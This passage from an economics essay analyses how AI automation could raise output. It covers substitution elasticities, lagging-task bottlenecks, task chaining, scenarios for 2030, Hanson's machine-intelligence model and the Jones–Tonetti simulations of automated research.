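This economy has an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm. Remote work makes up three quarters of the accounting firm's costs and one quarter of the bricklaying firm's, and in-person work makes up the rest. Within each firm, the two kinds of work can barely replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.01. Customers switch between the two products very easily, with an elasticity of 44. Accounting initially receives 34 percent of customers' spending.

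The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average of the two:

$$\sigma = 44\,w + 0.01\,(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{0.34 \times 0.66 \times (0.75-0.25)^2}{0.42 \times 0.58} = 0.23$$

The numerator of $w$ measures how much the firms differ in their use of remote work, because customers can substitute one kind of work for the other only by switching between products that use them in different proportions. The denominator contains the economy-wide shares of remote and in-person work. (The reply gives the remote share as 34 percent, but its settings imply 42 percent.) The result is a σ of 10.1, almost exactly Barnett's high case, and an economist who observed small changes in this economy would correctly measure that value.

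Now remote work becomes a thousand times more plentiful:

1. Accounting becomes much cheaper than bricklaying, because it uses more remote work. Customers abandon bricklaying almost entirely.
2. The bricklaying firm's in-person workers move to the accounting firm, which needs them because it cannot replace in-person work with remote work. The accounting firm began with 8.5 of the economy's 58 units of in-person work and ends up with all 58, so its output rises 6.8-fold.
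3. Accounting was 34 percent of total output at the start, and customers regard it as nearly interchangeable with bricklaying. Total output therefore rises to about 0.34 × 6.8, or 2.3 times its starting level.
4. Everybody now buys accounting, so customers have nothing left to switch to. The weight $w$ falls to almost zero, and σ falls from 10.1 to nearly 0.01. More remote work adds nothing.

Extending the measured σ of 10.1 to the full thousandfold change would have predicted a gain of about 380-fold.

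The ceiling does not depend much on these numbers, which are deliberately extreme. An elasticity of 44 between accounts and walls is unrealistic. The reply cites a well-known calibration by Baqaee and Farhi, which uses 0.9 for consumers choosing between the products of different industries. If customers' elasticity is 0.9 and the elasticity inside each firm is 0.5, the economy starts with a σ of about 0.6, and its output can reach at most 2.1 times the starting level. The extreme example has almost the same ceiling, although its measured elasticity is 17 times as high.

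The gain is far larger in another version, where remote work makes up 99 percent of the accounting firm's costs and only 1 percent of the bricklaying firm's. Customers' elasticity is 10, and the elasticity inside each firm is still 0.01. Output then rises about fiftyfold before it levels off, because the accounting firm needs very little in-person work for each unit it produces. The size of the gain depends on whether customers would be content with products that need almost no lagging work. Software and digital entertainment are close to being such products, but housing, food and nursing are not.

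The example shows that data from small changes cannot rule out a fall in σ as AI spreads, but none of this proves that σ will fall. Low estimates are uncertain in the same way, because a σ of 0.3 measured from modest price changes might rise once firms had a strong enough reason to work differently.

### Whether σ is higher in the long run

Optimists can fairly object that most of the lowest estimates describe firms that have not had time to change. A builder who gets free architectural drawings still needs the same number of hours on site for this year's houses. Over ten years, the builder could use much more design work per house, with AI planning every part for a factory to make and a small crew to bolt together. Design would then have replaced some of the bricklaying, but estimates from annual data would not include that change.

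Customers can also change what they buy. A person needs only so much housing, and *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post, argues that as people become richer they buy goods worth more for their weight, such as semiconductors and medical devices. If much of the value of these goods comes from research, design and coordination, cheap cognitive work could add a great deal of value without a matching increase in physical work. This would raise σ, since people would be choosing design-heavy products over labor-heavy ones.

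Industries that became more productive have both shrunk and grown as shares of the economy. Barnett contrasts American farming, which shrank to 1 or 2 percent of the economy, with British textiles, which took up a larger share after power looms and spinning machines made cloth cheap. The outcomes differed because people wanted more clothes but could eat only so much food. Cheap cognitive work might resemble cloth, because AI can produce so many different things.

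But much of what richer people buy still requires other people's work. The forum post also mentions increasingly elaborate hospitals, and a hospital full of advanced equipment employs many nurses. In Baumol's evidence, retailing and higher education kept their customers as they grew more expensive over decades, long enough for households to change their habits. Firms have had half a century to redesign their work around ever cheaper computing, yet its share of spending has fallen since 2000. That record is consistent with a long-run σ of around 0.9, given the hundredfold price drop assumed earlier, and hard to reconcile with 4 or 10.

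A σ that rises over time would also make a sudden jump in output less likely, but the eventual gain would be larger. Suppose AI quickly supplies a thousand times as much remote work, and σ climbs from 0.3 to 0.87 over twenty years as firms redesign their products. Output would rise by 19 percent soon after the AI arrived, then grow by an average of 7 to 8 percent a year until it reached 5.2 times its starting level. That would be the fastest sustained growth in American history, but only a quarter of the 30 percent a year that counts as explosive.

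A σ between 0.2 and 0.5 is the most defensible choice for the first few years after near-simultaneous automation. Over two or three decades, a value near 1 is quite plausible, and the evidence does not exclude a somewhat higher one.

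## Working out how fast the gain would arrive

Automating many tasks at nearly the same time brings the gain forward but doesn't necessarily make it larger. In a CES economy, output depends on which tasks machines do, not the order in which they were automated. Automating a third of all tasks in one year therefore leads to the same output as automating them one by one over thirty years. How steeply output rises depends on how quickly the tasks left to people run out and on whatever delays firms in using AI that already works.

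### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose an economy has 100 equally costly tasks, machines can do unlimited work on the automated ones, σ is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs. The fixed-input formula then reduces to $1/f$, where $f$ is the share of tasks left to people. Automating the first 50 tasks doubles output, automating the next 40 multiplies it by 5, and automating 9 of the last 10 multiplies it by 10. At σ = 0.3, the same three steps multiply output by 1.35, 2.0 and 2.7, so the gains are smaller but still increase with each step.

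The late tasks differ from the early ones only in that fewer remain. When 100 tasks hold output back, automating one removes a hundredth of the problem, and when two tasks do, it removes half. Growth therefore depends on the proportional rate at which $f$ shrinks:

$$g = \frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\times(\text{rate at which } f \text{ shrinks})$$

At σ = 0.5 the multiplier is 1, so if machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks every year, automation adds about 2 percent a year to output. If they instead take over 5 of the original 100 tasks every year, growth rises from 5 percent in the first year to 10 percent in the tenth, 33 percent in the seventeenth and 100 percent in the nineteenth. An economy could therefore pass the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth even if the number of tasks automated each year stayed constant.

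This also means that studying tasks separately understates the effect of automating them together. In this economy, automating any 10 tasks alone raises output by 11 percent. Compounding nine such gains gives 2.6 times the starting output, but automating all 90 tasks together gives 10 times.

Cognitive work would probably be automated first, when each additional task adds relatively little to output. If AI automated a third of today's tasks, output would be multiplied by 1.5, but automating the same number when machines were already doing 60 percent of today's tasks would multiply it by 6. Automating many tasks at once matters most if it includes the last tasks, which depends largely on how soon capable robots follow.

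The steep part of the curve also requires machines to do far more work than people did. The next table shows total output, as a multiple of its starting level, for different increases in the work done on each automated task.

| Tasks automated | Unlimited | 100 times as much | 10 times as much | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 2.0 | 1.98 | 1.8 | 1.33 |
| 90 of 100 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.82 |
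| 99 of 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.98 |

If AI only doubles the amount of work done on each task it takes over, automating the last 9 tasks in the table raises output by 9 percent instead of multiplying it by ten. AI that is cheaper than people, but far from free, would therefore raise output fairly evenly.

### When a sequence of tasks switches at once

The CES formula treats tasks as separate purchases. In a real workplace one task feeds into the next, and passing work back and forth between a person and a machine takes time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. A person who uses AI for one step has to write the request and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one, so a chain of ten steps takes no more checking than a single step. The drawback is that one failure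 anywhere spoils the whole chain, and the person has to try again. If an attempt takes $t$ minutes of the person's time and AI succeeds at step $i$ with probability $q_i$, the expected time is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person 5 minutes, and that requesting and checking AI's work takes 1 minute. AI never fails at nine of the steps but often fails at the sixth, where its chance of success is $q$.

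1. At first the person does the sixth step by hand, and AI does one chain before it and another after it. The job takes 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 minutes, down from 50.
2. Giving all ten steps to AI would take $1/q$ minutes. This becomes the better choice once $q$ passes one in seven. Taken alone, the sixth step would not be worth giving to AI until $q$ passed one in five.
3. As $q$ goes on rising toward 1, the time for the whole job falls from 7 minutes to 1.

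The sixth step was a tenth of the original work, yet automating it well makes the job seven times as fast. However, both arrangements take 7 minutes at the moment the firm switches, so its costs don't drop suddenly when it reorganizes. They only start to fall faster.

Demirer and colleagues get the same pattern in an example that also includes wages and the cost of passing work between employees. They measure AI quality by its chance of completing a task of standard difficulty. Below a quality of 0.25, AI is no use and the product costs 18. The cost then falls gradually to about 12.5 as quality rises to 0.77, when the firm puts both steps of the process into one chain. From there, improvements in AI cut the cost more than thirty times as steeply as just before, to 4.2 at a quality of 0.9 and 2 at a quality of 1.

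The position of the hard steps matters as well as their number. A lecturer can give AI a whole block of preparation, while a tutor does similar work in small pieces between exchanges with a student. Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining the O*NET list of tasks by occupation with records of which tasks people do with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and used another language model to put each occupation's tasks in order. Tasks done with AI tended to be next to one another, and occupations whose suitable tasks were scattered used AI for fewer tasks. These are correlations, and the task order is a language model's estimate, though the results were similar with ten other ways of asking for it.

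Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* describes a different mechanism, in which doing one task makes a worker better at related tasks. In an example of his that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. When AI writes the code, the programmer has to debug unfamiliar code. If debugging goes half as fast, four hours of it become eight and AI saves no time. If it goes three quarters as fast, it takes five hours and twenty minutes, and the programmer saves a third of the day. Once AI can debug too, it saves the whole day. The first tasks automated in a group of related tasks therefore add little or nothing to output, and workers may keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest.

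*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) returns to Kremer's case, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. In its model, a worker with fewer tasks can spend longer on each. Suppose a worker divides four hours equally among four tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets. A machine then takes over one task and does it half as well as the worker did. The other three tasks now get 80 minutes each and improve by a third, so the product's value still rises by 19 percent (0.5 × (4/3)³ ≈ 1.19).

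The freed time also makes the worker harder to replace on the remaining tasks. In this example, the first machine is worth adopting once it reaches 42 percent of the worker's original quality, and the second at 59 percent. The third has to match the original quality, and the fourth has to be four times as good. In practice, quality would stop rising at some point, however long the worker spent on a task. A firm in this example would adopt machines one at a time, but Gans and Goldfarb show that a firm may also have to automate several tasks together, even when machines improve smoothly.

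### From one firm to the whole economy

None of these models implies that national output would jump. If AI improves gradually, even a single firm's output does not jump at the switch, as in the ten-step job. It would jump if AI improved suddenly. In the ten-step job, a new model that raised the success rate at the sixth step from 10 to 90 percent would cut the time from 7 minutes to 1.1 as soon as the firm adopted it.

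Many such leaps can still add up to a smooth rise in total output, because firms switch at different times. Suppose each firm doubles its output in the year it switches, and a tenth of firms switch each year. Total output then grows by 10 percent in the first year and about 5 percent in the last. If all the firms switch within two years instead, it grows by 50 percent and then 33 percent. Total output jumps only if AI improves, and firms respond, so quickly that differences between firms barely spread out the gain. AI is more likely than earlier machines to cause such a jump, because a developer can offer a better model to every customer on the same day.

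This arithmetic assumes that customers will buy from whichever firms have already switched. If they need every firm's product, the last firms to switch hold back the total, just as lagging tasks do.

Demirer and colleagues derive a smooth CES production function for a whole economy from firms that each need inputs in fixed proportions. They assume that all firms choose the same arrangement before learning how well AI works for them, and they work backward from the CES formula to the spread of AI quality that would produce it. Their result explains how an economy can look flexible even though its firms are rigid, but it doesn't show whether those firms would reorganize at different times.

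One of the effects Trammell describes would grow with scale rather than average out. If machines learn from their own and one another's experience, automating two jobs has more than twice the effect of automating one, because what machines learn in one job helps with the other. This is the strongest reason in this literature to think that automating tasks together does more than automating them one by one.

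In the simulations of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data from one task can help to automate another, but this gives automation a one-time boost and leaves its long-run speed unchanged. When tasks are complements, automation advances roughly with the logarithm of time, so it advances as much between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10, and a long tail of tasks stays with people. If the share left to people halved between the first and second years, it might halve again only by the fourth year, and then by the eighth. Each halving would double output at σ = 0.5 but take twice as long as the last, so growth would slow even as the economy moved along the steep part of the curve.

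### Three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed attempt to estimate when the gain would arrive is the September 2026 working paper by Korinek and colleagues for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. They consider three paths for the US economy without assigning them probabilities. In all three, AI affects only cognitive occupations, σ is 0.5, and GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

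| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labor's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks that uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all labor's work that uses AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
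| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The third row is the product of the first two, so modest differences in the inputs lead to very different results. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Even in the extreme scenario, growth in 2030 is only about half the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth, though it would be extraordinary by US historical standards.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI, including how soon it would match professionals at eight tasks and how widely people would use it at work. With the median answers as inputs, the model projects GDP about 8 percent above its path without AI, close to the result in the substantial scenario.

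These scenarios probably understate what would happen if AI automated most cognitive work at once. Even in the extreme scenario, AI is used for less than half of cognitive work in 2030, and the model excludes advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation. But the extreme scenario also requires very fast adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of labor's tasks and people used it for a tenth of the work on those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all labor's work. Reaching 30 percent by 2030 would take a 21-fold increase in three and a half years, which means doubling about every nine and a half months.

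### What holds the gain back

Solving the model's equations again with different assumptions shows how much each delay slows the gain. The first row below is the published result for the extreme scenario. The other rows assume that displaced workers find new jobs immediately, and leave out AI's small effect on research.

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | GDP above its path without AI |
|---|---|
| As published | 32% |
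| Workers change occupation without delay | 43% |
| The same, with AI used for all the work it affects | 92% |
| Workers change occupation without delay, but the capital stock gets no boost from AI | 5% |

Full adoption more than doubles the gain, so the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for matters more here than the difficulty of changing jobs. Part of that gap comes from the cost of reorganizing. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham quotes Peyman Shahidi, a co-author of the paper on chaining, as saying that the costs of adopting AI outweigh the gains until a firm reaches a threshold. One very hard step can undermine a whole chain, so a firm may have good reason to wait even when AI is excellent at most of its work. Korinek and colleagues put the share of US firms using AI at 18 percent in late 2025. They note that earlier technologies generally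 spread much more slowly than AI does in their scenarios, although people have taken up the leading language models quickly.

The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that most of the gain would disappear if the country could not add to its capital. AI in this scenario costs 45 percent as much as the worker it replaces, and most of that cost is for capital such as chips and data centers. If the supply of capital were fixed, every new data center would take resources from some other use. The cost of renting capital would rise by 57 percent, and people would remain cheaper than AI for nearly a third of the work it could otherwise take over. The earlier ceilings for unlimited machine work do not include this effect because they were calculated as if AI's work were free.

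The published scenarios assume a generous supply of capital. The capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental cost of capital, which Korinek and colleagues acknowledge is more than five years of saving at historical rates could fund. They justify this by noting that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which takes only a year or two to build and is financed partly by investors around the world. Power stations and factories can take longer to build, so a shortage of either could easily push the gain toward the lower figures in the table.

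The supply of computing is a bigger obstacle to raising output to many times today's level. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the hardware and electricity to simulate one worker would cost about $15,000, assuming software as efficient as the human brain. Ten billion digital workers, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for automating remote work, would then cost $150 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years. On that trend the cost would fall to roughly $9 trillion after ten years, and more efficient software could lower it sooner. In the meantime, the price of computing could rise if everyone tried to buy it at once.

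Workers changing occupation explain the difference between 43 and 32 percent. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. The true delay could be longer, because Korinek and colleagues assume that someone who moves into construction or care work immediately earns the going wage despite being inexperienced.

Delays slow growth when they differ between firms, or when a shortage of chips, electricians or money forces firms to wait in line. If every firm instead had to wait exactly two years for its data center, output would rise just as steeply, but two years later. Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment lags of a few years reduce explosive growth only slightly in a model where AI can replace all labor. That is plausible for growth that continues indefinitely. A one-time gain is more sensitive to delays, because a longer queue spreads the same total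 rise over more years.

### Hanson's quick changeover

In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modeled an economy with almost none of these delays. Output depends on labor, computers and other capital:

$$Y = A\,(H+U)^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}$$

where $H$ is human labor, $U$ is the work of machines able to replace people, $M$ is ordinary computers, $K$ is all other capital and $A$ is the general level of technology. There is no date on which anyone invents machine intelligence. Computers get steadily cheaper, and at first nobody builds machines to replace people because people cost less. Once the price has fallen far enough, investors build as many as the economy can use, and the machine workforce then grows much faster than the human population.

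The growth rate before and after the changeover is

$$g = \frac{g_A + \tilde{\alpha}\,n + \tilde{\gamma}\,p}{1-\beta-\tilde{\gamma}}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth of general technology, $n$ is the growth of the human population and $p$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ and $\tilde{\gamma}$ are the importance of the work done by people and by computers. Hanson sets $g_A$ at 1 percent, $n$ at 1.5 percent and β at 0.5, and has computer prices halve every two years, so that $p$ is about 35 percent.

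Before the changeover, people's weight is 0.25 and computers' weight is 0.02, and the formula gives growth of 4.3 percent a year. Afterward, computers have all 0.27 and growth is 45 percent a year, enough to double output every 18 months. Growth rises because falling computer prices count for far more and a larger part of each year's output can go into building more computers to do the work. Unlike the one-time gains discussed so far, this faster growth lasts as long as computers keep getting cheaper.

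The suddenness comes partly from assuming that computers become competitive at all human jobs at the same time. Hanson acknowledges that automation has been more gradual, and reports that the main results hold when machines take over different jobs at different prices. A more important assumption for timing is that firms can instantly build and use any amount of capital. But in the scenarios for 2030, the supply of capital is one of the main limits on the gain.

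Hanson also allows for work that only people can do, perhaps because customers like the status of having a human servant. If people keep a weight of 0.05, a fifth of their original share, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. The slowdown is small because σ is 1 in the production function, so lagging tasks can never cap output. With σ at 0.5 and nobody moving into the human-only jobs, the 20-fold ceiling calculated earlier for a 5 percent lagging share would apply. An economy that doubled every 18 months would reach that ceiling in about six and a half years, after which it could grow only as fast as the remaining human work.

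## Adding the effect of automated research

Most of the gains calculated so far are level effects, after which growth returns to roughly its old pace. Research could change this, because a richer economy can pay for more of it and AI can do much of the work. Some of the new ideas will lead to better machines, which will take over tasks that people still do and so raise output again. Growth would keep speeding up if each round of ideas made the next one larger.

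### Why ideas get harder to find

Davidson argued in his 2021 report that a similar loop drove growth for thousands of years. New ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. He dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose. Since about 1900, growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant. AI could restart the loop, because extra output would buy more AI systems, which would find more ideas.

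The loop has to overcome diminishing returns. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years, yet income per person has grown no faster. Jones and Tonetti represent this with a growth rate of ideas equal to

$$g_Q = c\,\frac{R}{Q^{3}}$$

where $Q$ is the stock of ideas, $R$ is spending on research and $c$ is a constant. If the stock of ideas doubles, research has to become eight times as large to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Conversely, if research rises to eight times its previous path and stays there, the stock of ideas ends up twice as high as it would have been. Technology therefore rises in the long run by about a third of a percent for every 1 percent of extra research.

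Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 for this number, and Korinek and colleagues use 0.35. All three values are based on estimates that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. The papers' very different conclusions about growth don't come from different assumptions about how hard ideas are to find.

### When machines do all the work

In their 2019 chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that growth can accelerate without limit if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. If machines do every task in producing goods, output is $Y = AK$, where $K$ is the stock of machines and $A$ is technology.

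Suppose the economy invests 20 percent of its output, 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and the capital is worth two and a half years of output. Capital and output then grow by 3 percent a year (0.2/2.5 − 0.05). If technology doubles, each machine produces twice as much and growth rises to 11 percent. Another doubling raises it to 27 percent. But if human researchers improve technology by 1 percent a year, each doubling takes about 70 years.

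Automating research as well shortens the wait. As the stock of machines grows, it does more research, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the equations, output becomes infinite on a particular date, which economists call a singularity. Output can't become infinite in a real economy, so the result means growth would keep accelerating until something outside the equations, such as a shortage of energy or land, stopped it.

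Erdil and Besiroglu give a more general condition. They write output as $Y = AK^{\beta}$, where β is below 1 if something that investment cannot increase, such as land, holds production back. Growth accelerates if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} + \beta > 1$$

where $\lambda/\phi$ is the long-run effect of research on technology, the 0.32 above. To see why, suppose the economy doubles both its machines and its research. Better technology multiplies output by $2^{0.32}$ and the extra machines multiply it by $2^{\beta}$. With β at 1, output rises 2.5-fold, so the economy can afford to more than double its machines and research next time. The condition holds for any β above 0.68.

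Today's economy fails the test because investment cannot produce people. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so doubling machines and research raises output only about 1.65-fold, and the acceleration fades. AI lets investment expand some of the work that earns labor the other 60 percent. To raise the share that investment can expand from 40 to 68 percent, AI would have to take over tasks worth 28 percent of all costs, a little under half of what labor earns. The broadest of the earlier estimates puts cognitive work alone at 42 percent of all costs.

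This makes explosive growth look surprisingly easy to achieve, but the calculation treats cost shares as fixed, which requires a σ of 1.

New ideas may not be necessary for explosive growth if AI can replace all labor. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and let investors build digital workers. At their 2023 estimate of $15,000 per digital worker, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its income, an ordinary savings rate for a rich country. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

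### How lagging tasks weaken the loop

When σ is below 1, machines' share of costs shrinks as machines become plentiful, which weakens the loop. Suppose AI takes over all the cognitive work in the broadest estimate, so that machines and other capital account for 82 percent of costs and people's work for 18 percent. At σ = 0.5, people's share rises in proportion to output as machines are added. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition fails when that share passes 32 percent, which happens once the added machines have raised output to 1.8 times its starting level. At σ = 0.3, it happens after output has risen by only 28 percent.

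Research still raises output after that, but each round raises it by less than the last. Bottlenecks limit growth in the same way in the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, even when machines do nearly everything. A singularity therefore requires ideas that eliminate the lagging tasks, or at least keep shrinking them quickly.

In his report, Davidson lists limits to automation among the main objections to explosive growth and grants that some of the objections are partly convincing. He argues that if AI automates tasks quickly enough, capital and technology alone can have increasing returns, and the old loop can start again. This is a fair reply to the claim that a few lagging tasks make explosive growth impossible in principle. But it assumes that AI can replace people very effectively in both research and production, which by definition it cannot yet do in lagging tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu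 report that Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

Growth can also be explosive for a while when automation is only partial. Epoch AI's GATE allows only σ below 1, but Korinek and colleagues group it with models of growth accelerations driven by very capable AI. The reallocation formula shows how this could happen. If AI took over 40 percent of all work by cost within three years, output would rise 2.8-fold, or 41 percent a year, assuming that σ is 0.5, machine work is unlimited and all the displaced inputs move to the remaining tasks. This growth would end after three years unless AI went on to take over more tasks.

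### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti built the most detailed simulation of the whole loop. The latest full version of their paper is dated March 29, 2026, and Jones showed newer figures in slides on May 1.

1. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research. Research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, so automating production automates research to the same extent.
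2. Research adds to the stock of ideas. One percent more ideas makes people 0.5 percent better at every task, but makes machines 4 or 10 percent better, depending on the calibration.
3. Firms hand a task to machines when that becomes cheaper. Machines are much worse at some tasks than at others, so the hardest ones switch last.
4. Output rises, and research spending rises with it.

The March paper sets σ at 0.3 and has two calibrations, which differ in how fast machines improve. In the slower one, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the gap that Jones and Tonetti estimate for American private business since 1950. In the faster one, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. Jones calls this case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

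For each calibration, Jones and Tonetti consider three possible endings:

- **Full automation.** Machines eventually become cheaper than people at every task. Capital's share of income rises to 100 percent and growth explodes.
- **Near-full automation.** People always do something, but their share of tasks shrinks toward zero. Capital's share stays a little below 40 percent. This is the baseline.
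- **Incomplete automation.** People keep 3 percent of tasks forever. Capital's share falls to zero, and growth eventually drops to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

The table shows the baseline. Income is per person, as a multiple of what it would have been if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

| Calibration and date | Growth, May | Income, May | Growth, March | Income, March |
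|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, about 2050 | 2.3% | 1.04 | 2.2% | 1.03 |
| Private business, about 2075 | 2.6% | 1.15 | 2.5% | 1.13 |
| Private business, about 2100 | 3.0% | 1.38 | 2.9% | 1.35 |
| Computers, 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| Computers, 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 | 9.6% | 2.4 |
| Computers, 2050 | – | 23.5 | – | 7.4 |

(Jones and Tonetti do not date every point. The dates for private business are the ones at which their growth and income figures agree. The March text places the 13 percent gain in 2060, but its growth rates would not produce that much until about 2075.)

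In the private business calibration, the three endings are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so whether people keep 3 percent of tasks forever or none makes no practical difference this century if automation continues at its historical pace. Part of the small acceleration is unrelated to research. The model starts with an unexplained drag on growth of 0.6 percentage points a year, which Jones and Tonetti assume slowly fades.

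The computer calibration comes close to what optimists expect. In the May figures, growth averages about 24 percent a year during the 2040s, and in the March paper income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. But these dates are too early to take literally, because the simulation begins in 2020 and, in the May version, starts with growth of 4.7 percent a year, which the real economy has not achieved. If, starting in 2027, machines throughout the economy improved at the computer industry's pace, growth would reach 13 percent a year in about 2047.

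The projections changed considerably within a few months. In the January draft, income was 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060, and growth reached at least 5 percent within 75 years in every scenario. By March, growth in the main calibration had become much slower. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a February talk, says that income becomes infinite in about two centuries if automation is complete. In the May slides, growth in the computer case was considerably faster than before. Bayesian Investor reports that Jones now uses a σ of 0.2. A lower σ alone should have slowed growth, so other settings seem to have changed too.

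### Why even the explosive case takes decades

Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the loop in one number, Φ. It is the percentage by which income per person rises in the long run when research rises by 1 percent, counting the extra tasks that machines take over and the extra machines that the economy can afford. With their settings,

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{3}\left(0.5 + \frac{s}{1-s}\,\theta\right)$$

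where θ is the percentage by which machines improve when ideas increase by 1 percent, and $s$ is capital's long-run share of income, about 36 percent. For private business θ is 4.13 and Φ is 0.95. For computers θ is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

Because research is a fixed share of output, a Φ above 1 means that each round of research pays for a larger one, and growth explodes. With Φ at 0.95, each round is 5 percent smaller than the last. Growth then settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth $n$:

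$$g = \frac{\Phi\,n}{1-\Phi}$$

With the population growing by 1 percent a year, this gives 19 percent. The table shows lower rates because the economy takes centuries to get near this one. The rate is also extremely sensitive to Φ. If research has a long-run effect of 0.32 instead of a third, the rate falls to about 10 percent. With 0.35, Φ is almost exactly 1 and there is hardly any limit on growth. Nobody can measure the effect of research that precisely, so the 19 percent should not count as a forecast.

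Under the research equation, a Φ of 2 does not produce an explosion within a few years because the growth rate of ideas rises slowly at first. In the computer calibration of the March paper, ideas start out growing by 1 percent a year, while output and research grow by about 5.2 percent, including population growth. Because of the cube in the formula, research must grow by 3 percent a year just to keep ideas growing at 1 percent. The growth rate of ideas therefore rises by only about 2.2 percent in the first year, from 1.00 to 1.02 percent. At that pace it would take 32 years to double, though the pace does pick up. In the private business calibration, research grows by 3 percent a year, just enough to keep the growth rate of ideas constant.

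Growth also needs ideas to turn into automation. As long as capital's share is stable, income per person in this model grows at roughly

$$g = (\text{rate at which people improve}) + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. (The multiplier is larger than the $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$ used earlier because displaced workers now move into the remaining tasks.) At σ = 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year. The computer calibration starts at 4 percent and private business at 1.7 percent. As Jones puts it in the paper behind his talks, growth cannot accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

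The same relation shows how sensitive the slow result is to its inputs. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ by adding people's improvement to $x/(1-\sigma)$ and dividing by the economy's initial growth of 3 percent. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ for private business would rise from about 1 to 1.3, and growth would eventually explode there too. If ChatGPT's labels overstated past automation by a factor of two, Φ would fall to about 0.6. Neither change would make growth explosive in the near term, because growth in the first years depends on how many tasks machines are taking over at the time.

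### Bottlenecks inside research

Research is a collection of tasks, and some of them may lag. An AI system can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but patients still have to take each one for months before anyone knows whether it works. Testing a new battery requires a laboratory, and testing a new way of training AI requires time on scarce chips. In a 2025 paper on AI in research and development, Benjamin Jones applies the weak-link argument to the production of ideas. Jones and Tonetti report that he uses cost shares, as they do, and that he suggests bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research.

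The fixed-input formula gives a rough estimate of this limit. Suppose AI suddenly does unlimited amounts of some research tasks, while the laboratories, chips and people doing the rest stay the same. The next table shows how much research would increase, and how much higher the stock of ideas would then be than without AI. It uses Jones and Tonetti's research equation, assumes ideas would otherwise grow by 1 percent a year, and leaves out any further feedback.

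| Share of research costs that lags | σ within research | Research | Ideas after 10 years | Ideas in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Half | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| A tenth | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| A tenth | 0.5 | 10 | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| A tenth | 0.75 | 1,000 | 6.4 | 10 |

If half of research costs go to lagging tasks, the effect on ideas is only 3 to 8 percent after ten years. The later rows show why people who think research is mostly thinking expect a much larger effect. When only a tenth of costs go to lagging tasks, the result depends heavily on σ, which is even less well known within research than for the economy as a whole. The figures would be higher if the loop also made the remaining experiments cheaper.

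Korinek and colleagues find an even smaller effect in their scenarios for 2030. They assume that research receives a given share of GDP, so AI increases research only as much as it increases GDP. If GDP rises by 5 percent, for example, research also rises by 5 percent, which raises productivity growth from 1 percent a year to about 1.05 percent. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 32 percent. A permanent increase in research of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but most of that takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent higher.

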